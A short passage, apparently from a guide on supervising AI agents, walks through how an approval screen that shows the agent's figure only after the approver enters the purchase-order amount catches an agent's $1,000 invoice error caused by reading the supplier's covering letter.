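Suppose the agent recommends paying a $9,400 invoice when the purchase order is for $8,400. Under the original role, the approver sees a tidy memo from Heath Ledger and may sign it. Under the new one, the screen shows the agent's figure only after the approver has opened the purchase order and entered $8,400. The approver then holds the payment and reports the mismatch. The owner discovers that the agent has been reading the total from the supplier's covering letter, corrects the agent's instructions and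 searches for earlier invoices with the same fault.
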